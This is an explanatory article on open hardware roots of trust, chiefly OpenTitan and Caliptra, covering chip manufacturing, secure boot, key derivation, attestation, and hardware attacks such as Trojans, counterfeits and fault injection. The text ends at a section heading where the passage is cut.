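# Open and Auditable Chips: OpenTitan, Caliptra and the Verification of Hardware

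## What has to be true before a chip can be trusted?

A computer chip is a circuit of transistors and wires on a small piece of silicon. Every program depends on chips behaving as their designers intended, so engineers build a root of trust (RoT) into many devices. This is a small chip, or a block within a larger one, that checks the first code a device runs and holds the keys that identify the device. If the root of trust fails, every check that relies on it fails too. Most manufacturers keep their root-of-trust designs secret, but two projects publish theirs: OpenTitan, whose chip ships in Chromebooks, and Caliptra, a block for data-centre processors. Both are now in production, according to *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding flaws in such designs.

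Outsiders can read a published design, but they can't tell from it what is inside the chip they have. Several companies handle a chip between the source code and the finished device, and a mistake or a malicious change can enter at each of them.

### From source code to silicon

Chip designers write code, usually in SystemVerilog, that describes which values the chip's registers (its small internal stores) hold and how those values change at each tick of the clock. This level of description is called the register-transfer level (RTL). Few teams write all of the code themselves. Most license some ready-made parts, called IP blocks, such as processor cores or USB interfaces. The OECD notes in *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* that these blocks are often proprietary.

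Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the RTL into a circuit. A few vendors dominate EDA, including Cadence and Siemens EDA, whose histories SemiAnalysis traces in *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. The first step, synthesis, produces a netlist, which EDACafe's *1.2 Design Flow* defines as "a description of the logic cells and their connections". The gates in the netlist are abstract at first. *How a chip is designed* explains that the tool then maps each gate to a standard cell, a ready-made layout of one gate or storage element for a particular manufacturing process. Other tools then place the cells on the chip and route the wires between them.

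The factory supplies the standard cells in a process design kit (PDK), together with its design rules and models, and usually requires a non-disclosure agreement. Under such an agreement, even a team that wants to publish everything can't publish much of its layout.

That layout is a file of geometric shapes, commonly in a format called GDSII. The design team sends it off for manufacture, a step called tape-out, and can no longer change the hardware after that. The file usually goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. According to the OECD, fabrication accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending. This is why many chip companies are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. Integrated manufacturers are the exception, since they can do every step themselves.

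The foundry converts the layout into masks, patterned plates that act as stencils for light, and builds the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer. A small first batch comes back for testing, and All About Circuits notes that the results may require a redesign. In volume production, the wafer often goes next to a packaging and test company, which cuts it into individual chips, encloses them and checks for manufacturing defects. One standard test uses a scan chain, extra wiring that loads chosen values into the registers and reads the results back.

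A chip with a root of trust also needs an identity, and it normally gets one on the production line. The Caliptra 2.0 specification, from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, describes the procedure. Factory equipment burns a random secret into one-time fuses on the chip. The chip derives a key pair from that secret and requests a certificate, which the vendor's certificate authority signs. Anyone who trusts the vendor can later use the certificate to recognise the chip. The specification leaves production-line security, foundry integration and post-manufacture testing to the vendor.

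The chip then goes to distributors, board assemblers, warehouses and customers. Even a small chip whose makers wanted openness can involve many parties. A recent example is the Baochip-1x, a security microcontroller that the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described in *Baochip-1x* on his blog, bunniestudios. Crossbar designed most of the chip, Huang added open-source processor cores in unused space on the same piece of silicon, and TSMC manufactured it at 22 nanometres. Huang screened the first samples by hand, with an automated process to follow for the production wafers. Everything on the chip that computes on data is open to inspection, but the internal bus framework, the physical USB interface and the analogue parts are closed.

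### What a root of trust does when a device starts

When a device powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, which is code built into the circuit at the factory. The boot ROM determines whether to run the next piece of code, which sits in rewritable memory where an attacker may have altered it.

Secure boot uses digital signatures to check firmware before it runs. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in ROM or in one-time fuses. The boot ROM uses the public key to check the signature against the code, and does not start anything that fails. Each stage then checks the next in the same way.

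A valid signature shows who approved the code but not which release is running, and an old release with a known hole may still have a valid signature. Devices therefore also measure their code. Before each boot stage runs, the previous stage computes and stores a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. In attestation, the device sends a signed report of these measurements to someone elsewhere.

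A server processor with Caliptra inside it puts all of this together. In the simpler of the two modes that CHIPS Alliance specifies, a start goes roughly as follows:

1. The power-on logic starts two boot ROMs, the main processor's and Caliptra's.
2. The main ROM fetches Caliptra's firmware and passes it over. Caliptra's ROM checks the signature, records a measurement and starts the firmware.
3. Each stage of the processor's own firmware fetches the next stage, checks it, deposits its measurement with Caliptra and only then runs it.
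4. A remote party, for instance a customer of a cloud provider, asks for an attestation. Caliptra signs the stored measurements with a key that stays inside the chip, and the customer compares them with the values for the firmware it expects.

The customer can trust the comparison in the last step only if the signing key is in a genuine chip, and they rely on the factory's certificate to show that it is.

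Attestation also relies on the root of trust working as intended. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (August 2026) describes a flaw in versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of Caliptra's ROM. An attacker who already controls the firmware of a neighbouring controller can swap the code after its signature is checked but before it loads. The attestation still carries the fingerprint of the code that passed the check, so the remote party sees nothing wrong.

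### Three questions with separate answers

Even if a chip's signatures verify and its measurements match, someone who wants to rely on it still needs to know whether the design is correct and free of backdoors, whether the finished silicon matches the design, and whether the device in hand is the one the factory made. Each question requires different evidence, which different people can supply, though people often use the word "trusted" to cover all three.

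**Is the design correct?** In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which The Hacker News covered in *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The attack requires physical access to the device and a small circuit board, and takes less than two seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* explains how it exploits a USB controller designed by Synopsys. The controller stores up to three incoming setup packets, and when a fourth arrives it moves its write position back by a fixed distance. It also accepts undersized packets, which don't move the position far enough forward to offset this, so repeated short packets can push it back into memory that the boot ROM is using. Apple's code should have blocked the controller from accessing that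 memory, and on the A14 and later it appears to do so.

No rogue factory or fake phone comes into this. The chips are genuine, and the silicon carries the flaw because it matches the design.

**Does the silicon match the design?** In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who alters a clean design during manufacture. They allowed the attacker only to replace standard cells with others from the same library. A single employee with access to the layout files, or an outsider who intercepted them, could do that, and the factory would process the altered files as usual.

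The researchers compared cells from four manufacturing processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, in images from a scanning electron microscope. In every process they found pairs of cells that look the same or nearly the same but do different things. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal through unchanged and one that inverts it. As a demonstration, they swapped cells like these to build a backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor core. The backdoor gives an ordinary program privileges it should not have. The cells are indistinguishable only in images of this type and quality, but a reviewer could not find the backdoor by reading Ibex's public code, because the swaps don't change the code.

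**Is this the device that the factory made?** An attacker can impersonate a chip even if its design is flawless and the silicon matches that design exactly. The CHIPS Alliance specification covers an attacker who obtains a chip's secret before the chip reaches its owner. With that secret, the attacker can derive the same identity key and use it to sign attestations after the owner has installed the chip. The owner would see a valid certificate and measurements that look right, even though the attestations may be coming from another machine.

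Huang's *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (bunniestudios) describes a cruder attack, in which someone buys a product, tampers with it and returns it in its original box to the shop, which then sells it to another customer.

### Bugs, backdoors, Trojans and counterfeits

Intent and timing separate the things that can go wrong.

An accidental bug is a mistake in the design. Hardware has such bugs despite its reputation for being solid, because its designers write code. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (2024), Mell and Bojanova's catalogue for the US standards agency NIST, cites a rate of up to 25 bugs per thousand lines of delivered software and describes 98 ways an attacker could exploit weaknesses in a chip. Yet only 131 public vulnerability records concerned hardware as of February 2024, although more than 25,000 records are added each year. That low count is weak evidence that hardware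 is sound, because most chip designs are closed and few people can find the bugs.

A backdoor in the design is a flaw that someone put there on purpose. An employee could write it, a licensed IP block could contain it, or a compromised EDA tool could insert it during synthesis. In the code, it may look exactly like a mistake, so a reviewer who finds it may never learn whether it was deliberate, but has to treat it as a vulnerability either way. A backdoor inserted by a tool is harder to catch because it may not appear in the RTL at all.

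A "hardware Trojan" is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. A Trojan added during manufacture enters after the design team has finished, so the team's own tests cannot detect it. Tests on the finished chip may also miss it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that an attacker can design a Trojan to stay inactive during ordinary testing and activate only under rare conditions. The same paper says malicious firmware changes occur later, when a device is programmed, repaired or refurbished, and legitimate reprogramming can hide them.

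A counterfeit is a part that is not what its seller claims. It may be an old chip with new markings, a recycled chip, or a copy. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) adds overproduction, in which the fabrication plant may make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the rest. Such a chip can match the design perfectly, so inspecting its circuits will not reveal its illegitimate origin.

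The usual defences against counterfeit chips are modest. According to Huang's 2024 review in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, factory staff check the lettering on the package, the position of the mark beside the first pin and the moulding material, but "nobody even looks at the wires inside the chip". Many microcontrollers have an electronic serial number, but there is usually no easy way to check it with the maker.

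### Why users can check software and not silicon

Software faces many of the same threats. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code from many contributors, and almost none of its users have read any of it, but they can rely on people who have. Developers track every change with hashes, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. If the project supports reproducible builds, any third party can compile the same source and get the same program, bit for bit. A user can then hash the downloaded copy and compare the result with the published value to confirm that it is the copy the experts examined. The check takes moments, and the user can repeat it just before running the program.

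Huang writes in his essay on trustable hardware that there is no "hardware hash function" that ties the developer's intent to the object in a user's possession. Someone with the full RTL still lacks the foundry's cell library and the factory, and would learn little about one chip by examining another from the same factory. The most detailed inspection methods destroy the chip, so they can be used only on a sample, not on the part that goes into the computer. Nondestructive methods show less detail or cost much more.

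Hardware is also verified at a different time and place from where it is used, so it can be altered in between. *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020) compares buying verified hardware to checking a file's hash on the server, then downloading and running the file without checking it again. Because the chip itself computes the hashes that protect software, a malicious chip could return the expected hash for altered code.

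Huang concluded from this that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". He has a strong case on manufacturing and custody, because publishing RTL doesn't show whether the silicon matches the design or who handled the chip after it left the factory. But the claim goes too far on the correctness of the design. Outsiders can look for flaws in a published design, and Huang himself grants that open hardware can embody "a more correct and transparent design intent".

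### Flaws that last as long as the device

A software maker can fix a flaw in an ordinary program by releasing a new version, but a flaw in a chip's boot ROM or RTL is built into the silicon. Designers can include fuses that redirect small pieces of ROM code to a correction, according to MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues such weaknesses. The space for corrections is limited, and some of the code that starts the hardware and checks the signatures on patches can never be patched. Software can sometimes work around a hardware fault, but not a fault in code that runs before any update has loaded.

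The boot ROM of the Nvidia Tegra X1 chip in Nintendo's Switch console had a buffer overflow, a common kind of programming error, in its recovery mode. Attackers could use it to run any firmware they liked. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, the flaw could be fixed only in newly made consoles, so earlier ones will always have it.

This permanence matters more now that AI agents can search hardware designs for flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built one such system, and maintainers have confirmed 64 of its findings in open root-of-trust projects as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. If such a bug is found before tape-out, the design team has to do some rework, but if it is found afterwards, attackers may be able to exploit it on every device already sold. Agents will also keep improving while those devices are in service.

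AI has also raised the value of what the chips protect. A company that rents data-centre processors to run its models puts the models' weights, the numbers produced by training, on hardware it did not design and cannot open. Caliptra's specification covers graphics processors and other accelerators as well as ordinary server chips, and gives critical priority to devices that can handle unencrypted user data.

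## What does OpenTitan provide?

OpenTitan is a published design for a root of trust, with the boot code, tests and documentation that a chipmaker needs to build on it. Google started the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit founded at the University of Cambridge. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains why. Google had used off-the-shelf roots of trust since 2009, but their vendors gave it little or no access to the source. By 2014 it had concluded that it would get stronger assurance only by designing its own. With OpenTitan, it opened the design to everyone and shared the work with partners, including the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton, ETH Zurich and the disk-drive maker Seagate.

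lowRISC maintains the project. It runs the governing board and technical committee, looks after the legal framework and employs engineers who design and verify the hardware. Anyone can use the design under the Apache 2.0 licence, whether or not they join as a member. OpenTitan counts more than 300 contributors and more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, a figure that includes the test code as well as the design.

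The name "OpenTitan" refers to both this public design and the chip that Nuvoton makes from it, but the two differ. Nuvoton combined the published RTL with closed components, such as analogue circuits and memories. According to OpenTitan, the main branch of the repository now holds a second-generation design, while the documentation for the first production chip is on a branch called earlgrey_1.0.0. Anyone reviewing the chip in a Chromebook needs to use that branch.

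The OpenTitan chip is harder to obtain than the code. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says readers can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves. But lowRISC's *OpenTitan* says the Nuvoton parts are not sold on the open market, and recommends that newcomers start with a simulator or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

### Inside Earl Grey

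OpenTitan calls each complete design a "top level" and names it after a tea. Earl Grey is the stand-alone chip, which Nuvoton produces. It is a small computer with 128 KiB of main memory, 1 MiB of flash storage and a 32 KiB boot ROM, and it connects to the rest of the device through ordinary interfaces such as SPI and USB.

Earl Grey's processor is Ibex, the open-source core in which Dorschel and colleagues planted their demonstration backdoor. The chip runs two copies of Ibex in lockstep, meaning that both execute the same program while a circuit compares their results. If an attacker corrupts one copy with a laser or a voltage glitch, the results no longer match and the chip raises an alert. The main clock runs at 100 MHz, with deliberate jitter to make glitches harder to time. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions and take the same time whatever data it handles, so that its power use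 and timing reveal less about the data.

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography use numbers that are hundreds or thousands of bits long, which a 32-bit processor has to handle in small pieces. Earl Grey therefore has a second, specialised processor, the OpenTitan Big Number accelerator (OTBN). Engineers can add new algorithms to OTBN by writing software for it. One fixed circuit encrypts data with AES, and two others, HMAC and KMAC, compute hashes and authentication codes using the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families respectively.

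A key manager derives the chip's secret keys and hides their values from software, so compromised firmware can't read them directly. The alert handler collects warnings from the other blocks, including the lockstep comparison and the tamper sensors, and can respond with anything from an interrupt to a full chip reset.

Finally, OpenTitan has 2 KiB of one-time-programmable (OTP) memory. The factory uses it to store data that must not change later, such as the public keys for secure boot. The memory also holds the chip's life-cycle state, which records whether the chip is still in testing, in production use or back at the maker for repair.

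### From the ROM to the owner's firmware

OpenTitan splits authority over the chip between two parties. The Silicon Creator is the party whose public keys go into the chip at manufacture, and it stays the same for the chip's whole life. The Silicon Owner is whoever controls the chip at the moment. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* assigns the boot stages to them as follows:

| Stage | Where it sits | Who signs it | Who can replace it |
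|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | Fixed in the silicon | Nobody | Nobody |
| ROM_EXT, the "ROM extension" | Flash | Silicon Creator | Silicon Creator |
| BL0, the first owner stage | Flash | Silicon Owner | Silicon Owner |
| Kernel and later code | Flash | Silicon Owner | Silicon Owner |

When the chip starts, the hardware lets the processor execute only the ROM. The ROM can read the flash but can't yet run anything in it. It finds up to two copies of ROM_EXT and tries the one with the higher security version first. If the signature check fails, it tries the other.

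Each copy comes with a manifest that contains a public key for checking its signature. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* notes that an attacker could easily sign an altered image with their own key and include the matching public key, so the ROM accepts the manifest's key only if it matches one in OTP memory.

OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes eight slots for these keys, four for each of two signature schemes. The slots hold different types of key, including test keys, which work only while a chip is in factory testing or back for repair. A thief therefore could not use a stolen test key against chips in the field. Firmware can revoke a key after the chip has shipped.

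Next, the ROM hashes the ROM_EXT image together with values it reads from the chip, such as the device's identity number. This lets the Silicon Creator issue a release for a single chip, because on any other chip the hash differs and signature verification fails. If the signature is valid, the ROM makes the ROM_EXT code executable and jumps to it.

ROM_EXT then checks BL0 in the same way against the owner's keys. Before starting BL0, it write-protects the Silicon Creator's memory. From then on, the owner's firmware can't change the boot settings directly. To switch to a new firmware version, for example, it writes a request to a small memory that survives a reset, then restarts the chip. ROM_EXT processes the request during the next boot.

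The signature checks control which code can run. The key manager then derives the chip's keys from a factory secret, mixing in a measurement of each stage as the chip boots. Altered firmware therefore gets different keys, and the chip's attestation certificates also change.

### Changing owners without the manufacturer

OpenTitan's ownership transfer lets customers release their own firmware without the vendor's signature. The chip stores the owner's public keys, and ROM_EXT checks the owner's firmware against those keys alone. If a chip runs only vendor-signed code, the vendor has to co-sign every release of a customer's firmware, so even an urgent fix has to wait for another company. Google describes the benefit of ownership transfer as being "in full control of your own update schedule".

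The keys can also move with the chip. OpenTitan has a draft specification that lets one owner pass a chip to the next "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". Suppose a company sells a used server:

1. The buyer creates a set of keys and sends the public owner key to the seller.
2. The seller signs an unlock command that names the buyer's key, and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT checks the signature and puts the chip into a state in which it will accept only that buyer.
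3. The buyer receives the server, writes a new owner configuration and installs firmware in the spare half of the flash, all signed with the buyer's keys. The chip tries to boot it.
4. If the boot works, the buyer signs an activation command, and the chip locks itself to its new owner. If it fails, the old firmware is still there and the buyer can try again.

Each command includes a random number that the chip replaces after every successful step, so nobody can replay an old unlock command. Owners can also divide authority among several keys. The most valuable key, which signs the configuration, can stay offline while a separate key signs everyday firmware. An owner can also restrict the unlock key so that it can't transfer ownership of the chip. Unlocking the chip for any new owner is the riskiest option, because anyone who handles it in transit could then claim it.

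With ownership transfer, the manufacturer no longer signs the owner's firmware, but the Silicon Creator still signs ROM_EXT, the program that enforces the owner's rights. A Creator who turned malicious, or came under legal pressure, could sign a ROM_EXT that ignores the owner's keys. The changed measurement should show up in attestation, but the boot process would not stop that ROM_EXT from running. So the owner still has to trust the Creator, though no longer the previous owners.

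Not every product will offer the feature either. OpenTitan's older *Ownership Transfer* specification lets a manufacturer fix a single owner for a product and disable transfer, so someone who buys a Chromebook can't tell from the public design whether they could take ownership of the chip inside. The specification also prevents the Silicon Creator from unlocking a chip that an owner has locked.

### Why true is 0x739

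Correct code is not enough if an attacker can make the processor execute it incorrectly. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen moment, for example by briefly lowering its voltage, to try to change a stored value or make the processor skip an instruction.

Programs usually store "false" as 0 and "true" as 1. These differ in a single bit, so one flipped bit can turn "signature invalid" into "signature valid". OpenTitan's security code uses two less obvious numbers, which OpenTitan's *Software APIs* define as 0x739 and 0x1d4 in hexadecimal. In binary they look like this:

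| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0x739 | 11100111001 |
| False | 0x1d4 | 00111010100 |
| Positions that differ, marked 1 | 0x6ed | 11011101101 |

The bottom row has eight ones, so to turn false into true, an attacker has to flip those eight bits and leave the other three alone. Flipping one bit turns 0x1d4 into a number that is neither true nor false, so a check that requires exactly 0x739 still fails.

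The developers picked the values at random within a few limits. Both have 11 bits, so a RISC-V processor can load either with one instruction. The developers also avoided values that are bitwise inverses of each other, because a fault that flipped all 11 bits would then turn false into true. Flipping every bit of the chosen value for false, 0x1d4, gives 0x62b, which is neither true nor false.

This protects the stored answer, but the program still has to act on it, usually with a branch instruction that means "if the signature is invalid, stop". A glitch that makes the processor skip that instruction would let the boot continue even though the stored value correctly records the signature as invalid. So the program compares the value again after taking the "valid" path. OpenTitan calls this second comparison a tautology under normal execution, because the program reaches it only if the signature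 was valid. If the comparison fails, something has interfered with the processor, and the program halts.

An attacker now needs two glitches, one for each check, and the jittering clock makes both harder to time. An attack is still possible. The second check also looks odd in the code, and a reviewer who doesn't know about glitches could easily mistake it for a leftover and delete it. MacDonald and colleagues had to explain such patterns to their bug-finding agents for this reason.

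### A boot signature for the quantum era

A large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most secure boot relies on today. No such machine exists yet, but the ROM cannot be changed after manufacture, so a device that will still be in use in fifteen years needs protection from the start.

The first OpenTitan chip supports two signatures on its boot code. One is a conventional elliptic-curve signature, and the other uses SLH-DSA, previously called SPHINCS+, whose security depends only on hash functions. If both are enabled, an attacker would have to forge both. Google describes the chip as the first commercially available open-source root of trust with this kind of boot.

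*Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, by engineers who added the scheme, reports that their prototype took about three times as long to check the extra signature as to check an elliptic-curve one. They later cut verification to about 9.3 milliseconds, which is hard to notice when a laptop starts. They still didn't want to impose the check on every user, so they suggested a setting in OTP memory to turn it on or off.

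The chip uses SLH-DSA only to check signatures, and OpenTitan lists only RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms in the first chip's public-key library. Someone with a quantum computer might therefore be able to forge the chip's attestations, even if they couldn't get false firmware past the ROM.

### From tape-out to Chromebooks, and perhaps data centres

The project took more than six years to go from public announcement to product. OpenTitan dates the announcement to November 2019 and the first Earl Grey tape-out to November 2023. Nuvoton began fabricating production chips in February 2025, and in March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale. By then the repository had grown from 2,500 code changes at launch to more than 29,200.

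Google also said in March 2026 that it was preparing the chip for its own data centres and expected to deploy it there later in the year. Public statements do not settle whether it has. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, by Fraunhofer AISEC, the German laboratory that tested the chip, describes it as present in Chromebooks and "soon" in Google's data centres. In late November 2026, lowRISC's website mentioned use in "several Google products and services" without naming data centres, and the latest milestone on the project's timeline was still the Chromebook launch. The website's wording would fit a deployment that has begun, but it is too vague to confirm one.

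### Darjeeling, Peppermint and a second Earl Grey

Earl Grey is a separate chip on the circuit board, so an attacker with physical access can tap or interrupt the wires that connect it to the main processor. Chip designers can build OpenTitan's second top-level design, Darjeeling, into a larger processor or a chiplet (one of several small pieces of silicon in the same package). The chip company Rivos has put Darjeeling into server processors, and in October 2025 it announced that it had loaded the secrets and keys into its Darjeeling-based root of trust during production. The fate of Google's own OpenTitan deployment is unclear. Caliptra reuses some OpenTitan blocks.

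Peppermint is for wearables, sensors and microcontrollers, where space and battery life are limited. It sleeps most of the time and wakes only for security tasks such as checking a firmware update. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced it in August and included a supporting quote from Sesame AI, which is developing smart glasses. lowRISC already lists Peppermint among the available top levels, but it planned the design work for the second half of 2026 and expects to finish verification and software in the first half of 2027.

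The second-generation stand-alone chip, Earl Grey 2, is still in development. It closes the gap in attestation by adding ML-DSA, a faster post-quantum signature scheme that the chip can use both to sign and to verify. It also adds ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. OTBN gets new instructions to run both schemes and to prevent power measurements from revealing their secrets.

Earl Grey 2 also replaces flash and fuses with resistive memory, so manufacturers can build it in newer processes. It can switch to CHERIoT, a version of the RISC-V instruction set in which the hardware checks that each pointer stays within the memory it is allowed to access. That would block many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in firmware, including buffer overflows like the one in the Tegra X1's boot ROM. Earl Grey 2's boot ROM grows sixfold, to 192 KiB, which leaves more room for mistakes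 that can't be patched.

### What stays closed in the shipped chip

OpenTitan publishes the digital logic of Earl Grey, from the processor to the alert handler, and the source code of its boot ROM. To make a working chip, a manufacturer also needs analogue circuits, the foundry's memories and power components, and some vendor-specific software. lowRISC describes all of these as proprietary and typically closed-source. The foundry's cell library is usually confidential too.

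The largest closed block is the Analog Sensor Top. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* documents how it connects to the rest of the chip, but the circuits inside are Nuvoton's. These circuits generate the clocks, regulate the voltage, produce the raw random numbers and detect physical tampering. Nuvoton also controls the settings that turn on most of the block's countermeasures. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the public logic responds correctly to a tamper alarm, but not that the sensor will raise one when it should.

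The random numbers matter most, because the chip's cryptography depends on secrets that nobody can guess. Public logic around the source runs health checks that would catch stuck or badly biased output. But a malicious designer could evade these checks by building a source that produces a predictable sequence, since such a sequence can be made to pass any ordinary statistical test.

The OTP memory, which holds the boot keys, is another closed part. According to documentation in Google's OpenSecura repository, OpenTitan supplies a generic model of it so that people without the proprietary component can still simulate the design. With the model, they can test how the public logic uses the memory, but they need a real chip to test whether physical attacks can extract the memory's secrets.

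## What does Caliptra provide?

Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a server processor, graphics chip or solid-state drive controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 within the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. CHIPS Alliance (2022) took over the open-source implementation that December. Like OpenTitan, Caliptra publishes its RTL and firmware under the Apache 2.0 licence. The founders kept the design narrow and ask chipmakers to adopt it unmodified, so that a cloud company can rely on the same root of trust in every device it buys.

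### Inside the processor, with a limited view

When Caliptra launched, the root of trust was usually a separate chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* named Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell among the companies that used one. A separate chip such as Earl Grey has its own storage and keeps working when the processor's firmware is damaged. But its wiring on the circuit board is exposed, so an attacker can feed it different data from what the processor receives.

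Caliptra sits on the same silicon as the circuits it serves, so its messages travel on wires inside the package. An attacker would have to open the package to reach them, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the working specification for version 2.1, puts such attackers out of scope.

But in passive mode, the simpler of its two modes, Caliptra signs the measurements that the processor's own boot code supplies. It doesn't read the processor's firmware itself and can't check that the measurements are correct.

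The basic block, the core, also leaves firmware updates and recovery to other components. CHIPS Alliance argues that this does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can defeat update and recovery functions wherever they are. That is a fair point about physical attackers, but operators also need to recover from failed updates and remote attacks, so a server with only the core needs another component on the board to handle recovery.

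### ROM, First Mutable Code and Runtime

Caliptra has its own small RISC-V processor, which runs three programs in turn. The ROM runs first and is permanent. The First Mutable Code (FMC) runs next and is the first program that the vendor can change between releases. The Runtime firmware runs last and stays active to answer requests from the rest of the chip.

The FMC and Runtime arrive together in one signed package. Before running either, the ROM checks the package as follows:

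1. It hashes the vendor's list of public keys and compares the result with a value in the chip's fuses. It also checks that nobody has revoked the key in use.
2. It checks two sets of signatures, the vendor's and the owner's. Each party signs with a conventional elliptic-curve scheme, and the newer versions can require a post-quantum signature as well.
3. It hashes the FMC and Runtime and compares the results with the signed table of contents.
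4. It compares the release's security version number with a counter in the fuses. If the number is too low, the firmware doesn't run, even with valid signatures.

The "owner" is the company that operates the device, such as a cloud provider. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's keys, the chip boots only firmware that the owner has signed. If they don't, the ROM accepts whichever owner key comes in the package but records that key in the attestation, where a remote party can see it.

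Caliptra gives owners less freedom than OpenTitan's ownership transfer does. An owner can block a vendor's release of Caliptra firmware but can't issue one alone, because Caliptra always requires the vendor's signature.

The whole boot takes less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz, according to CHIPS Alliance. After that, the operator can replace the Runtime without restarting the server, which CHIPS Alliance calls a hitless update. The FMC can change only at a full restart, because a new FMC needs a new identity, and creating one after boot would require Caliptra to keep its most sensitive keys available.

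### One changed byte, different keys

Caliptra derives its keys with DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. Each stage of firmware gets a secret that depends on the previous stage's secret and on the hash of the new code:

CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, H(firmwareₙ₊₁))

CDI stands for compound device identifier, the standard's name for a stage's secret. H is a hash function. HMAC combines a secret with other data so that nobody can compute the result without the secret or recover the secret from the result.

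The chain starts with the random secret that the factory burns into the fuses. At a cold start, Caliptra's hardware reads the secret, derives the first key from it and clears it, so software never handles the secret. At the FMC stage, the ROM also mixes in the owner's key and the chip's security state, including whether its debug port is open, so opening the port also changes the keys.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how a change in firmware affects later secrets. Instead of using HMAC, it multiplies the current secret by 37, adds the hash of the next firmware and keeps the last three digits. The hashes below are made up, but as with a real hash function, changing one byte of the code gives a completely different value.

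| | Original code | One byte of FMC changed | One byte of Runtime changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting secret | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Hash of FMC | 204 | **619** | 204 |
| FMC's secret | 148 | **563** | 148 |
| Hash of Runtime | 731 | 731 | **305** |
| Runtime's secret | 207 | **562** | **781** |
| Hash of the processor's firmware | 088 | 088 | 088 |
| Secret for the final signing key | 747 | **882** | **985** |

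In the first column, 37 × 512 + 204 is 19,148, which leaves 148. In the second column, only the FMC has changed, but every later secret is different, even though the Runtime and the processor's firmware are the same. In the third column, the FMC's secret stays at 148 because the change comes after it.

Each stage generates its signing keys from its secret and keeps that secret from the next stage. An attacker who takes over the Runtime gets the Runtime's keys for that version of the code, but can't compute the FMC's keys. When the vendor fixes a hole in the Runtime, the device generates new Runtime keys, which the attacker can't compute either.

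Ordinary updates also change the keys, so a server that has locked its data to the old final key would lose access to that data. Caliptra can calculate in advance which public key the processor's new firmware will produce, so the server can lock the data to that key before restarting.

### What a remote verifier checks

A verifier, such as a customer or the cloud provider's own security team, never sees these secrets. It gets a chain of certificates, each signed with the key from the one before:

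| Certificate | Who signs it | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the factory identity | The vendor's certificate authority | The vendor vouches for this chip |
| LDevID, the local identity | Caliptra's ROM, with the IDevID key | The key belongs to the same chip, and may include randomness that the owner added |
| FMC alias | The ROM, with the LDevID key | Which FMC started, the owner's key and the debug state |
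| Runtime alias | The FMC, with its alias key | Which Runtime started |
| Leaf | The Runtime, with its alias key | What the rest of the chip reported about its firmware |

The LDevID defends against someone who copied the factory secret before the chip was delivered. On receiving the chip, the owner can burn new random data into one of two small sets of fuses. The LDevID key then depends on both secrets, so the stolen one is no longer enough to derive it. This works only if the owner registers the new key in a setting where the thief can't substitute another. Operators will also be able to install their own identity certificates.

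CHIPS Alliance gives an example that uses the whole chain. Suppose Runtime version B has a serious vulnerability, while A and C are sound. A server started with A, then was updated to B and later to C without a restart. A report of its current firmware looks fine because it now runs C, but an attacker may have exploited the vulnerability while B was running.

Caliptra keeps a cumulative measurement as well as the current one. At each update, the hardware hashes the old cumulative value together with the new measurement, so the sequence of measurements A, B, C gives a different result from A, C. Software can't reset the cumulative value without a restart.

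The verifier sends the server a random number and gets back the certificates, a log of updates and a signature over the number. It then proceeds in order:

1. It checks the certificates down to the LDevID, to establish that the chip is genuine.
2. It compares the FMC's hash with a known good value. A sound FMC will have measured the Runtime correctly.
3. It checks that the Runtime alias certificate shows A or C. If B is running now, it stops and rejects the device.
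4. It repeats the hashing from the log and compares the result with the cumulative value in the leaf certificate. If they match, the log is accurate, and the verifier can look for B in it.
5. It checks the signature over its random number, which shows that the server hasn't replayed an old answer.

The log needs no separate protection, because any change to it would cause a hash mismatch. Version B could have altered other measurements in memory while it ran, but it couldn't remove its own measurement from the cumulative value.

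### The mailbox and its callers

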